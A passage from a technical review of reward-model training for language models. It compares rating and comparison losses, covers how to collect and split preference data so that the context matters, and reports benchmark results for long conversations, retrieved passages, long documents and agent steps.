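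The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. One version of the Bradley-Terry loss multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". They also tried training a model on ratings first and then on comparisons.

| Training | RewardBench score |
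|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the kind of label matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it, and that the two kinds work best together. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the table can't support fine distinctions. The researchers chose each model's learning rate and final version by its score on RewardBench itself, which can easily move a result by a few tenths of a point. The training data were not perfectly matched either. The researchers dropped 10% of the tasks from the comparison data because annotators disagreed widely, and another 22% because the average preference was close to zero. They also trained on ratings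 for two passes but on comparisons for only one, because a second pass made the comparison models overfit.

The combined result has better support, because the researchers also tested whether the extra training alone explained it. When they continued training the ratings-trained model on pairs derived from the same ratings, its score barely changed, at 92.9. Only the separately collected comparisons raised it to 93.7, so they must have contained information that the ratings lacked. The difference was larger when the researchers trained a policy directly on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The policy scored 38.1 on AlpacaEval 2 before this training, 40.4 after training on collected comparisons, and 32.6 after training on converted ratings. The converted ratings therefore made the policy worse by this measure.

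*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated this 2024 test on the same data with many different starting models, comparing regression with plain Bradley-Terry training. Regression performed much better. The 1.5-point gap in the table also favors regression, and the new result suggests that the two approaches may not perform almost equally on other models, as they did at 70 billion parameters. Part of the advantage could still come from the responses with no clear winner, which only the ratings dataset includes.

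*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that training on ratings should also teach a model to rank. A model that predicts both ratings in a pair accurately must also predict their difference accurately, so a small squared error on ratings limits the error on pairs. This limit is valid but can be too loose to help. The error on a difference is e₁ − e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the errors on the two ratings, and its square is at most 2(e₁² + e₂²). In the two-context example, predicting context averages gives a mean squared error of 0.1875, so the average squared error on differences can be at most 0.75. The actual figure is 0.5, which is within the limit, but the model still can't rank any of the pairs.

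Lee and colleagues study when regression on rating differences works better than regression on absolute ratings. They assume that the true reward is the sum of a part the model can represent and an arbitrary context offset that it can't. Regression on absolute ratings is then less accurate because fitting the offset distorts the model's other predictions, while regression on differences between responses to the same context is unaffected. But differences discard information about rating levels. If nearly all the responses to each context are of the same type, the differences within a context are mostly noise, and the model can learn what distinguishes good types from bad ones only by comparing rating levels across contexts.

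A simulation with 200 contexts and eight responses to each confirmed this trade-off. The measure was how far the chosen response fell short of the best one. In one setting, only 2% of responses were of the less common type. With no offset, regression on ratings had a shortfall 0.004 smaller than learning from comparisons did. With the largest offset tested, its shortfall was 0.25 larger.

Their experiment with language models used 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 responses to each from a small Llama model. Existing reward models supplied the labels, and the researchers trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts. With at least 64 labelled responses per prompt, differences were better whichever reward model supplied the labels. With 512, differences reduced the shortfall by between 9.7% and 24.0%. Human annotators rarely label more than a handful of responses to a prompt, and the experiment shows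 no reliable advantage for differences with so few labels. The scorers were also linear functions of a frozen language model's hidden states, whereas developers normally train the whole network.

None of this tests the Bradley-Terry loss, but Lee and colleagues used it in a smaller experiment where reward models guided a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. With a linear head, training on preferences led to 16 correct answers out of 100, and training on numerical labels led to 15. With a small neural network instead, the results were 13 and 10. Each model had only one search run, so these differences could easily be chance.

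The paper's most useful advice for a developer with several rated responses per context is to train with different mixtures of the two losses, hold out some whole contexts, and keep the mixture with the lowest error on differences between ratings within those contexts. In the simulation, this came close to the better of the two methods in almost every setting. It failed only when every response to a context was of the same type, because the differences then contain no evidence about the other type. Holding out whole contexts prevents responses to the same context from appearing in both training and validation. The error should be measured on differences because the error on ratings would favour models that have learned the offset.

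### Strength of preference and many pairs per context

Annotators often report how much better one response is, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores this. Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, used it by subtracting a margin m from the score difference:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

If one response is rated 5 and the other 2, for example, the margin could be 3. If the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, this margin raises the loss from 0.201 to 1.70, even though the order is right. The loss becomes small only when the gap between the scores is well above 3. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 because the improvements diminished at larger scale, and that no modification of the loss has become standard. *CharacterFlywheel* also uses the loss without a margin.

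HelpSteer2-Preference gives little reason to bring the margin back. Starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the margin loss scored 91.5, the same as plain Bradley-Terry, while multiplying the loss by the preference strength m scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin penalises correct rankings too heavily and can push the model away from them. Multiplying the loss by m works like showing the model the pair m times. In the example above, this gives a loss of 0.60 when the order is right and 5.10 when it is reversed, so most of the penalty falls on mistakes. It may also help with labelling errors, which are more common when the preference is slight. Neither version constrains the context offset, because both depend only on the difference between two scores.

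Comparisons can also cause overfitting when a context has many responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the four to nine responses per prompt in InstructGPT gave between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs share a prompt and reuse the same few responses. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses, so a prompt with nine responses counts no more than one with four. Keeping the pairs together also saves computation, because the network can score each of nine responses once instead of running 72 passes for 36 separate pairs.

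The same averaging is useful for ratings converted into comparisons. Ratings of 2, 2, 2 and 1 give three usable pairs, whereas 2, 2, 1 and 0 give five. Without averaging, contexts with more varied ratings would count more in training only because they have fewer ties.

A developer can also use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices instead of splitting it into pairs. The judge picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the probability of choosing the top response first is e² / (e² + e^0.5 + e^−1) = 0.786. The probability of choosing the middle one next is 0.818, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.642 and a loss of 0.443. With two responses, Plackett-Luce is identical to the Bradley-Terry model. Starling, an early family of open chat models, used a loss of this kind. Plackett-Luce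 needs a complete ranking, so it is poorly suited to labels of 0, 1 and 2, where ties are frequent.

### Which labels suit which use

Ratings are better when each score must be interpretable on its own, and comparisons are better when only the order of responses to the same context matters.

Ratings have the clearest advantage when a developer is filtering a dataset. Wang and colleagues found that their regression model's scores usually stayed within the 0 to 4 range of its labels, so a developer can set a threshold such as 3 and know roughly what it means. Their best comparison-trained model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65 on RewardBench, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. A threshold on such scores has no clear meaning, although the model can still pick the best of ten responses to one prompt.

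| Use | Labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep responses that meet a fixed standard | Ratings | Squared error or ordinal |
| Check answers that are either right or wrong | Correct or incorrect | Binary cross-entropy |
| Pick the best of several responses to one context | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength if available |
| Train a policy with reinforcement learning | Comparisons, ideally after training on ratings | Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength if available |

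Wang and colleagues recommend comparisons for reinforcement learning because their most accurate model used them, but regression was a close second, so a developer with good ratings doesn't need to discard them. The forum user can start with ordinal or squared-error training on the existing labels and, if most contexts have several responses, try adding the loss on differences. New comparisons are worth paying for mainly where the model has to rank responses that now share a label, because converting the old ratings can't recover a preference that the annotators never recorded.

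## Collecting training data that makes the context matter

A reward model learns to use the context only if its training labels depend on the context. That dependence is weak in most preference data, because a reader can often guess the better response without seeing the question. Developers can strengthen it by choosing carefully which contexts and responses to label, and by adding pairs in which a good response to one context is labeled as a bad response to another.

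### What one record contains

Lambert describes the basic training example as a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. That is enough to compute the loss, but not to split the data properly or to find out later why the model prefers certain responses. A fuller record looks like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Context ID | tower-017 |
| Context | System prompt, earlier turns, documents, and the question "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" |
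| Response | "About 330 metres." |
| Label | 2, or "better than response B" |
| Annotator | Annotator 12, third version of the guidelines |
| Source of the response | Name of the model that wrote it, or "borrowed from trench-004" |

The context in each record has to match what the annotator saw. If the annotator read a whole document and the record keeps only the first page, some labels will depend on sentences that the reward model never receives. If the record instead includes a system prompt that the annotator never saw, the labels can't depend on it, so the model learns to ignore system prompts.

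In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model add five items to each comparison: the task category, how objective the preference is, how controversial it is, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators corrected these items in the part of the data they verified.

### Sampling, drawing and comparing

The contexts should come from the reward model's intended use. Public prompt collections are convenient, but their prompts tend to be easier than those from real users. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) presents a training set and a benchmark for Chinese reward models. Nearly all the existing models tested were less accurate on instructions from real users than on prompts from public datasets.

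The next step is to sample several responses to each context. Using many language models gives a wide range of quality, but it also lets the reward model learn which model's style is usually preferred. Using only one model removes that clue and makes the differences between responses subtler. If the scores will later be used to train a policy, many of the responses should come from that policy, since the reward model will have to rank its responses during training.

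Annotators then compare the responses with the full context in view. Wen and colleagues gave each prompt five responses and had five annotators each rank a different set of three: 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5, 4-5-1 and 5-1-2. These rankings contain 15 comparisons, but five responses make only 10 pairs, so half the pairs are judged by two annotators.

The answers can contradict one another, as when one annotator puts A above B, another puts B above C, and a third puts C above A. Wen and colleagues draw the preferences as arrows between responses and merge the responses in each loop into a tie. They repeat this until no loops remain, which leaves a ranking with some ties.

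Careful reading is not enough for some judgements, so Liu, Zeng and colleagues required their annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and to have code run before judging it. The annotators could consult language models but remained responsible for the verdict.

Agreement between annotators should be measured early, on a small batch. Two annotators who choose between two responses at random will agree about 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to a kappa of (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45. Low agreement can mean that the guidelines are vague or the annotators careless. It can also mean that the context doesn't show what the user wanted, in which case more annotators won't help but a fuller context might. Another remedy is to have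 the people who wrote the prompts judge the responses, since they know what they were asking for. PRISM and Community Alignment, two public datasets of chatbot conversations, use this method.

### How much data developers collect

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) gives the sizes of the versions of PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment that it uses. The table lists them alongside the data for InstructGPT and the two parts of the CHEEMS training set.

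| Dataset | Contexts | Responses per context | Comparisons | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 33,000 | 4 to 9 | 6 to 36 per context | Contractors |
| PRISM | 27,200 | about 4 in the first turn, then 2 | 57,900 | Authors of the prompts |
| Community Alignment (English part) | 45,800 | 4 | 137,000 | Authors of the prompts |
| CHEEMS, human part | 3,260 | about 5 | 37,618 | Annotators |
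| CHEEMS, GPT part | 27,861 | about 5 | 332,370 | GPT-4o |

Developers often combine several datasets. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used a public mixture of about 700,000 pairs, including 115,396 from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Smaller mixtures are still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, about half of them from HelpSteer3, where annotators rate each comparison on a scale from −3 to 3.

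The Skywork-Reward-V2 collection is far larger, at 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained on 26 million of them. In the first stage, human annotators verified a small portion, and language models labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers searched for new pairs similar to existing ones, adding more for those that the current reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence. They added up to eight for a pair ranked wrongly, but only one for a pair ranked correctly with 90% confidence. This stage produced about 1 million pairs.

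No humans took part in the second stage, which covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. If the reward model already agreed confidently with a pair's existing label, Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the pair without relabelling it. This saves a lot of work, but a reward model that relies on response style will also agree confidently with labels that favour a response for its style, so the filter may let those through. The resulting models scored very well on standard benchmarks, but one of them, the Qwen3-8B model, averaged only about 70% on RMGAP, where the right choice depends on the prompt.

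### Splitting by context

All the responses to one context should go into the same set (training, validation or test). If three responses to a question are in the training set and two are in the test set, the model can do well on the test by memorizing what the good answers to that question looked like.

Sometimes several contexts need to be kept together, such as questions about one document or successive turns of one conversation. Verhoeven and colleagues kept all of a user's conversations together, because a model that has seen a user's earlier choices may have learned that user's taste. Near-duplicate questions with different IDs cause the same problem. Verhoeven and colleagues cite RewardBench 2, whose developers reported a marked drop in accuracy after removing prompts similar to those in common training data.

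Verhoeven and colleagues also suggest holding out all the responses written by some of the language models. A reward model that has learned to recognise a few models' styles will lose accuracy on responses from a model it has never seen, and we can't detect that loss with an ordinary split.

Developers who borrow negatives from other contexts should first split the contexts into training and test sets, then borrow only within each set. Otherwise a test response may appear in training as a negative for another question.

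### Why the response alone often gives the answer away

In ordinary preference data, both responses in a pair were written for the same prompt, so both are on topic and the model never has to check whether a response fits the prompt. It can lower its loss by relying on any feature that is more common among the preferred responses, even one unrelated to the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that if 80% of the preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. In their own data mixture, about 60% were longer.

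Verhoeven and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by training reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and left out of five, so they could compare models that had seen it with models that hadn't. They then tried to predict the results from features such as the length, tone and complexity of the responses, whether they complied with the request, and which model wrote them. These features explained 52% of the variation on unseen PRISM pairs and 38% on unseen Community Alignment pairs.

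In PRISM, where 21 different models wrote the first-turn responses, the strongest predictor was which model wrote the response. The reward models gave higher scores to the style of the models that people usually preferred, and did much worse on unseen pairs where one of those models lost. They also scored longer responses higher. When the right response was very short, sometimes a single word, they tended to get the pair right only if it had been in the training data. These are the cases where the prompt matters most. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters and were only 63% accurate on PRISM, but a partial repeat with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

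### Adding responses from other prompts

The easiest way to make the context matter is to reuse good responses as negatives for other prompts, which requires no new labels. A response that deserves a high score for its own prompt should score lower than almost any on-topic response when it is paired with a different prompt.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested the idea in a method they call robust reward model training. To every prompt, they add the responses from two other records chosen at random. The prompt then has six responses, two of its own and four borrowed, which make 15 pairs. One is the original comparison, with its original label. Eight pair one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response is always labeled as better. The other six pair two borrowed responses and are labeled as ties.

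A text-only scorer can't learn anything from the eight mixed pairs, because each response wins four of them under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts, whatever its length or style. The ties remove the remaining reward for style, because two responses to other prompts should get the same score even if one is long and the other short. A scalar model can learn from a tie by minimizing the average of the losses for the two possible winners, which is smallest when the scores match.

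Most of these pairs are very easy, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma-2-9b-it, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept only those where its predicted probability differed from the correct one by at least 0.2. The ordinary model handled about two-thirds of the pairs well without any special training, so the filter left about 1.7 million of roughly 4.9 million. Adding the original data brought the total to 2.4 million training examples.

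| Test | Ordinary training | With responses from other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, best of 64 responses | 40.5 | 62.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, policy trained with DPO | 33.5 | 52.5 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4. The responses the robust model chose were also shorter, averaging 1,770 characters instead of 2,992 in the best-of-64 test. In another experiment, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, to see whether the models would learn it as a shortcut. The ordinary model then tended to pick responses that opened with this phrase, and the robust model did so less often.

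Better use of the prompt doesn't explain all of these large gains. ODIN, a rival method that corrects only for length, reached 48.3% in the DPO test, so correcting for length alone may account for about three-quarters of the improvement there. The robust model also trained on more than three times as many examples, and the study has no control with the same amount of other data. The study's reward model takes both responses as input and picks one, so the size of the effect may differ for a scalar model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), a later study of a different method, also found the added responses effective.

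Accuracy on reasoning fell by four points. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that stylistic shortcuts were already less of a problem in mathematics and code. The drop may also be partly because the original pairs, which teach the model to tell a correct solution from a nearly correct one, made up less than a third of the new training data.

The labelling rule assumes that even the rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt. But in safety data the rejected response may be dangerous advice, and the rule then trains the model to prefer that advice to a harmless answer about something else. The overall safety score still rose, so the damage was evidently limited. A developer could avoid the problem by leaving such responses out of the mixed pairs.

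### Negatives that are nearly right

A response taken at random from another prompt is usually about something else. The reward model can reject a pancake recipe as an answer to "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" just by detecting that the topics differ. Training on many such pairs can produce a model that matches topics well but still scores an answer of 300 metres as highly as one of 330 metres.

Responses borrowed from similar contexts make harder negatives. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) paired instructions that use nearly the same words but need different answers. In one pair, one instruction asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other for those in additive models, so the correct answer to each is a fluent, on-topic but wrong response to the other. They turned each instruction into a vector and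 kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, because instructions below that range differ too much in topic and those above it may mean the same thing, which would make the "wrong" response right.

Shen and colleagues built these pairs as a test, and reward models trained in the usual way scored barely above chance on it. The same search can also supply training data. The labels need some checking, because humans chose the matching response in 82.8% of a sample of 100, which suggests that a fair number of the borrowed responses were also acceptable or that the distinctions were too fine.

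A developer can also create near misses by editing the context. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives a strong language model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and uses its answer as the bad response to the original prompt. The good response comes from a weaker model. The bad response is therefore likely to be better written, so a reward model that relies on fluency will choose wrongly. According to the paper, the pairs would be too easy without this step. This method should not supply all the data, though, because a reward model could learn to always reject the strong model's style.

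Editing a response can also leave clues that show it was altered. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a set of code pairs whose creators inserted bugs into working programs. They had to remove clues such as comments about the error, or the reward model could have found the broken version without understanding the code. Such pairs teach attention to detail more than to context, since a program that crashes is wrong for any request. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates synthetic answers more systematically, using a causal graph that separates the attributes that determine an answer's quality from those that merely accompany it.

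The most demanding training pairs are preference reversals, in which a change of context flips the preference between the same two responses. Existing datasets mostly change a written criterion or a system prompt, and they are expensive because someone has to confirm that the change flips the preference.

### A scorer for workflow steps

Customer service agents often have to follow fixed steps, such as checking an account before offering a new promotional code. In *Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan (2023) trained a small reward model to judge whether a stretch of dialogue carries out a given step. Here x is the name of the step, and y is a block of turns by the customer and the agent.

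The data came from about 10,000 customer-service dialogues with labelled steps. For each step, the researchers paired a block that had the same label with a block that had a different one, and trained the model to score the matching block higher. A block about verifying identity is preferred when the step is "verify identity" and rejected when the step is "offer refund". This method produces many comparisons without new annotation and ensures that the preferred block depends on the context.

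They left the earlier conversation out of the input. They report that this helps the model focus on the block instead of a long history, and that it makes negatives easy to build. The second reason is convincing, because with the history included, a different name or order number would often reveal that a block came from another conversation. The first may be true, but they don't compare the scorer with a version that receives the history. Without the history, the scorer also can't detect whether the agent has asked for something the customer already provided.

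Min and colleagues compared the scorer with three human annotators on 100 outputs from each of several systems. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, which is modest for a score used as a training reward. The annotators' average rating of the policy rose from 0.29 to 0.35 out of 1 after training with the scorer, still clearly below the 0.46 they gave human agents' real dialogues. The scorer rated the trained policy and the human agents about the same, at 0.64 and 0.63. The easy negatives are a plausible cause. A block from the wrong step differs in subject, so the scorer never had to distinguish completing a step from talking about it.

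### Labels from a language model

Language models can label comparisons far more cheaply than people, and can be shown the context when they do. But a reward model trained on these labels also learns the labeller's biases. In the CHEEMS data, the responses GPT-4o preferred were on average 16% longer than those it rejected, while the difference for human annotators was under 2%.

Wen and colleagues trained reward models on each part and tested them on their human-labelled benchmark. The overall score is the average of the accuracy on pairs and the share of prompts for which the model orders every pair correctly.

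| Training data | Overall score | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o labels | 54.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o labels, balanced for length | 57.1 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered by a model trained on human labels | 63.2 | 90.9 |
| Human labels | 64.7 | 89.7 |
| Human labels plus balanced and filtered GPT-4o labels | 65.7 | 91.9 |

The human-labelled part had about a ninth as many comparisons but gave much better results than the raw GPT-4o labels. The benchmark favours it somewhat, because both were labelled using the same annotation procedure, but it was also ahead on RewardBench. The filter is the most useful result for a developer with little money, because a few thousand carefully labelled contexts can train a model that removes many of the bad labels from a much larger synthetic set. Balancing for length corrects only one bias, which is small compared with whatever the filter caught.

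### A worked budget

Suppose a developer can pay for 2,000 tasks, and in each task an annotator reads one context and ranks three responses. At three minutes per task, this is 100 hours of work. With the five-task scheme from CHEEMS, 1,750 tasks cover 350 contexts with five responses each. The CHEEMS benchmark has about seven usable comparisons per prompt out of a possible 10, and the rest are ties. At that rate, 350 contexts give about 2,450 pairs.

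The developer can use the other 250 tasks to collect edited contexts. In 125 of them, an annotator changes a context so that a response that had lost now wins. In the other 125, a second annotator checks the result without seeing the intended answer. If 80% of the edits pass, the dataset gains 100 preference reversals. The developer makes one edit for each test context and uses the rest for training.

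Using responses from other contexts requires no new tasks. Taking the best response from each of a training context's two nearest neighbours gives 560 candidate pairs across the training set. If a third of these pass a difficulty filter, as in the robust training study, about 190 remain.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 280 | 35 | 35 |
| Comparisons within a context | 1,960 | 245 | 245 |
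| Comparisons after an edit to the context | 72 | 0 | 28 |
| Comparisons with a borrowed response | about 190 | 0 | 0 |

The 245 test pairs come from only 35 contexts, so they may measure accuracy less precisely than their number suggests. For a model that is 75% accurate, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points if all the pairs are independent, but it could be as high as 7.3 points if the model tends to get the seven pairs from a context all right or all wrong. Labelling two responses for each of 1,800 contexts, and using the remaining 200 tasks for second opinions, would give fewer but far more varied pairs. This plan is better when the intended use covers many subjects.

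The forum user with ratings of 0, 1 and 2 can also reuse responses. They can pair a response rated 2 with a similar but different context and label the new record 0, once someone has checked a sample of these pairs to make sure the responses don't fit their new contexts.

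## Scoring within long conversations, documents and chains of steps

Most contexts in the earlier examples were single questions. A context can also be a long conversation or a whole document, and the policy may have written part of it. The score is still r(x, y), but the developer has to decide where x ends and y begins, and the reward model has to find the few sentences in x that matter.

### The last reply or the whole conversation

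Most reward models for conversation score only the last assistant turn and treat everything before it, including the assistant's own earlier turns, as context. A judging prompt in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) likewise has the judge read the full conversation, check two candidate replies for contradictions with earlier turns, and choose the one that better fulfils the final request. An earlier mistake affects the choice only through how the candidate replies handle it.

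A developer can instead treat all the assistant's turns as the response. The scorer in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) reads a whole dialogue and scores each item on a checklist 0, 0.5 or 1. This suits tasks that the assistant completes over several turns, since a recipe given in the first turn still counts in the fifth. But if a developer trains a policy on one score for ten replies, the score doesn't show which reply was responsible for it.

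*DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models respond to people in crisis, normally counts a criterion as met only if the final turn meets it. When it instead counted criteria met in any turn, a further 13.5% of criteria were marked as met, and agreement with clinicians fell from 91.2% to 83.2%. The clinicians were told to grade the last turn, so this drop doesn't prove that scoring the last turn is better, but it does show that annotators and the reward model need to score the same thing.

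People can find it very hard to label every turn separately. When the clinicians did so for *DistressBench*, their agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of about 0.03, compared with 0.64 for their labels of the final turn in the same conversations.

How much history to keep depends on what the score should measure. *Raincheck* (2026), a study of faster multimodal models, uses three dialogue benchmarks and gives the judge a different history for each. To score the quality of a dialogue, the judge receives the model's earlier answers. To compare two answers to the current question, it receives no earlier turns and is instructed not to penalise answers it can't see. To check an answer against five specific questions, it receives only the answer and the questions. Judging some qualities requires the whole conversation. *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset for conversations with images,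 has a separate global evaluation with criteria such as consistency of style.

Both responses in a preference pair should follow the same history. If two models each write their own earlier turns, their last replies have different contexts, and the context offset no longer cancels. Different histories also make it hard to tell why a model does worse in conversation. In *DistressBench*, models scored 0.685 on multi-turn tasks and 0.742 on single-turn ones, but the multi-turn tasks may be harder. *TurnWise* (2026) addresses this by comparing a model's reply in a conversation with its own reply to an equivalent single prompt. If the conversational reply wins less than half the time, the conversation probably lowered its quality.

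### Answers based on retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The reward model has to judge the response against those passages. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models on this task with 1,485 preference pairs. The questions came from 18 datasets, the passages from six search methods and the responses from 24 language models.

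Four commercial language models rated the responses. The researchers dropped prompts on which the ratings disagreed, averaged the remaining ratings, and kept pairs of responses whose averages differed by 1 to 2 points. On a sample of 300 pairs, the labels correlated with human preferences at 0.84.

The table compares the best model overall, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, which is a judge, with a strong scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2.

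| What the better response does | Judge, 70B | Scalar model, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a useful answer that fits the passages | 85.9 | 80.9 |
| Combines evidence from several passages correctly | 77.1 | 74.5 |
| Cites the right passage for each claim | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Avoids harmful or private content | 91.6 | 75.5 |
| Declines to answer when the passages are insufficient | 74.2 | 82.9 |
| Gives the true answer when a passage is false | 83.2 | 67.9 |
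| Overall | 78.3 | 74.5 |

Across all the models, accuracy was about 10 points lower on citations than on general helpfulness. To check a citation, the scorer has to match one sentence in the response with one passage, whereas it can often recognise a generally helpful answer from its wording.

The rows about insufficient and false passages are weaker tests of context use than they appear. Every question in the insufficient group lacks the necessary evidence, so a scorer that always prefers "I don't know" would do well without using the passages. In the group with false passages, a scorer that learned the fact in training can pick the true answer without using the passage. A stricter test would pair the same two responses with a passage that contains the answer, so that the correct preference reverses.

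There is also some doubt about the labels, because the four models that supplied the ratings were among the 45 tested, and they agreed with the labels only 59.5% to 69.2% of the time when choosing directly between two responses. This may be because rating each quality separately works better than making one overall choice, and the agreement with humans supports that explanation. Accuracy on the benchmark also predicted practical results fairly well. When seven reward models each picked the best of 32 answers, their accuracy on questions that need several passages had an average correlation of 0.80 with the improvement in the chosen answers.

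### Documents of up to 128,000 tokens

Some developers avoid long inputs by leaving the document out. As a baseline, *LongReward* (2024) gives a reward model only the question and the response, because the document doesn't fit within the model's input limit. The resulting scores can reflect whether an answer is clear and relevant, but not whether the document supports it.

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. It covers seven kinds of task, including summaries, citations, code and questions about documents. The reward model either picks the better of two responses or ranks several. The labels come from automatic measures, such as a summary's word overlap with a reference.

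In an initial test of four judges, the best one was nearly always right about single documents shorter than 1,000 tokens, but all four fell below 50% accuracy at 4,000 tokens. Some results were much worse than guessing, including 0% for Llama-3.3-70B on one task at 128,000 tokens, although Tang and colleagues describe the decline as a drop to no better than guessing. They found that judges often failed to give a verdict in the required format when the input was long, so part of the decline is a failure to follow instructions and doesn't show how well the judges can compare responses.

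Results for pairs in the full benchmark don't decline uniformly either. Con-J-Qwen2-7B is a small judge with an original input limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Model | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
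| Con-J-Qwen2-7B after long-context training | 65.4 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 73.9 |

Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B did better at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000, so length alone can't explain the failures. The pairs may also differ in difficulty across lengths, which would make comparisons between the columns unreliable.

The training behind the last row avoids the mistakes that even strong models make when they label responses to very long documents. Tang and colleagues first find the relevant passages and have a strong model judge the responses using only those. They then put the discarded passages back, so the reward model is trained on the full document with a label based on the short version. This works as long as the discarded passages are irrelevant. If one contradicts the response, the label will be wrong.

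Scalar models did surprisingly well. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.1 over both kinds of task without the new training, compared with 43.9 for the best judge Tang and colleagues trained, 40.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 37.5 for guessing. A scalar head can't produce a wrongly formatted verdict, which probably explains part of the gap. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests long responses instead of long contexts, also found that classifiers generalised better than generative models trained on the same data.

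Long-context training raised the Skywork model's average to 52.4. Accuracy on questions about documents rose from 64.6% to 74.2%, but accuracy on summaries fell from 80.5% to 73.5%. A developer with long documents can reasonably start with a scalar model whose input limit is high enough to fit them, and check each kind of task separately after any further training.

### Records of an agent's actions

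An agent is a system that completes a task through repeated actions, such as clicking and typing. *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests how well vision-language models can judge computer-using agents from screenshots. Anyone scoring agents with a scalar model instead of a judge would also have to choose how much of the record to include.

Human annotators labelled 272 complete runs as successes or failures, and 346 individual steps as good or bad, depending on whether the step raised or lowered the run's chance of success. They looked for bad steps that seemed reasonable, because a scorer is likely to miss them.

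One of the two prompts for judging steps gives the judge a record that stops at the current step, and the other gives it the complete run, including the later steps.

| Judge | Good steps accepted, truncated record | Good steps accepted, full record | Bad steps rejected, truncated record | Bad steps rejected, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 89.0% | 66.1% | 44.5% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5VL-32B | 79.8% | 67.8% | 41.5% | 59.8% |
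| GUI-OWL-32B | 71.4% | 89.0% | 50.6% | 26.8% |

With the truncated record, GLM and Qwen accepted more than half of the bad steps. *CUARewardBench* attributes this to the missing later steps, since a click can look sensible until its consequences appear. With the full record, both models caught more bad steps but also rejected more good ones, so overall accuracy barely changed, going from 67.9% to 66.9% for GLM and from 61.7% to 64.0% for Qwen.

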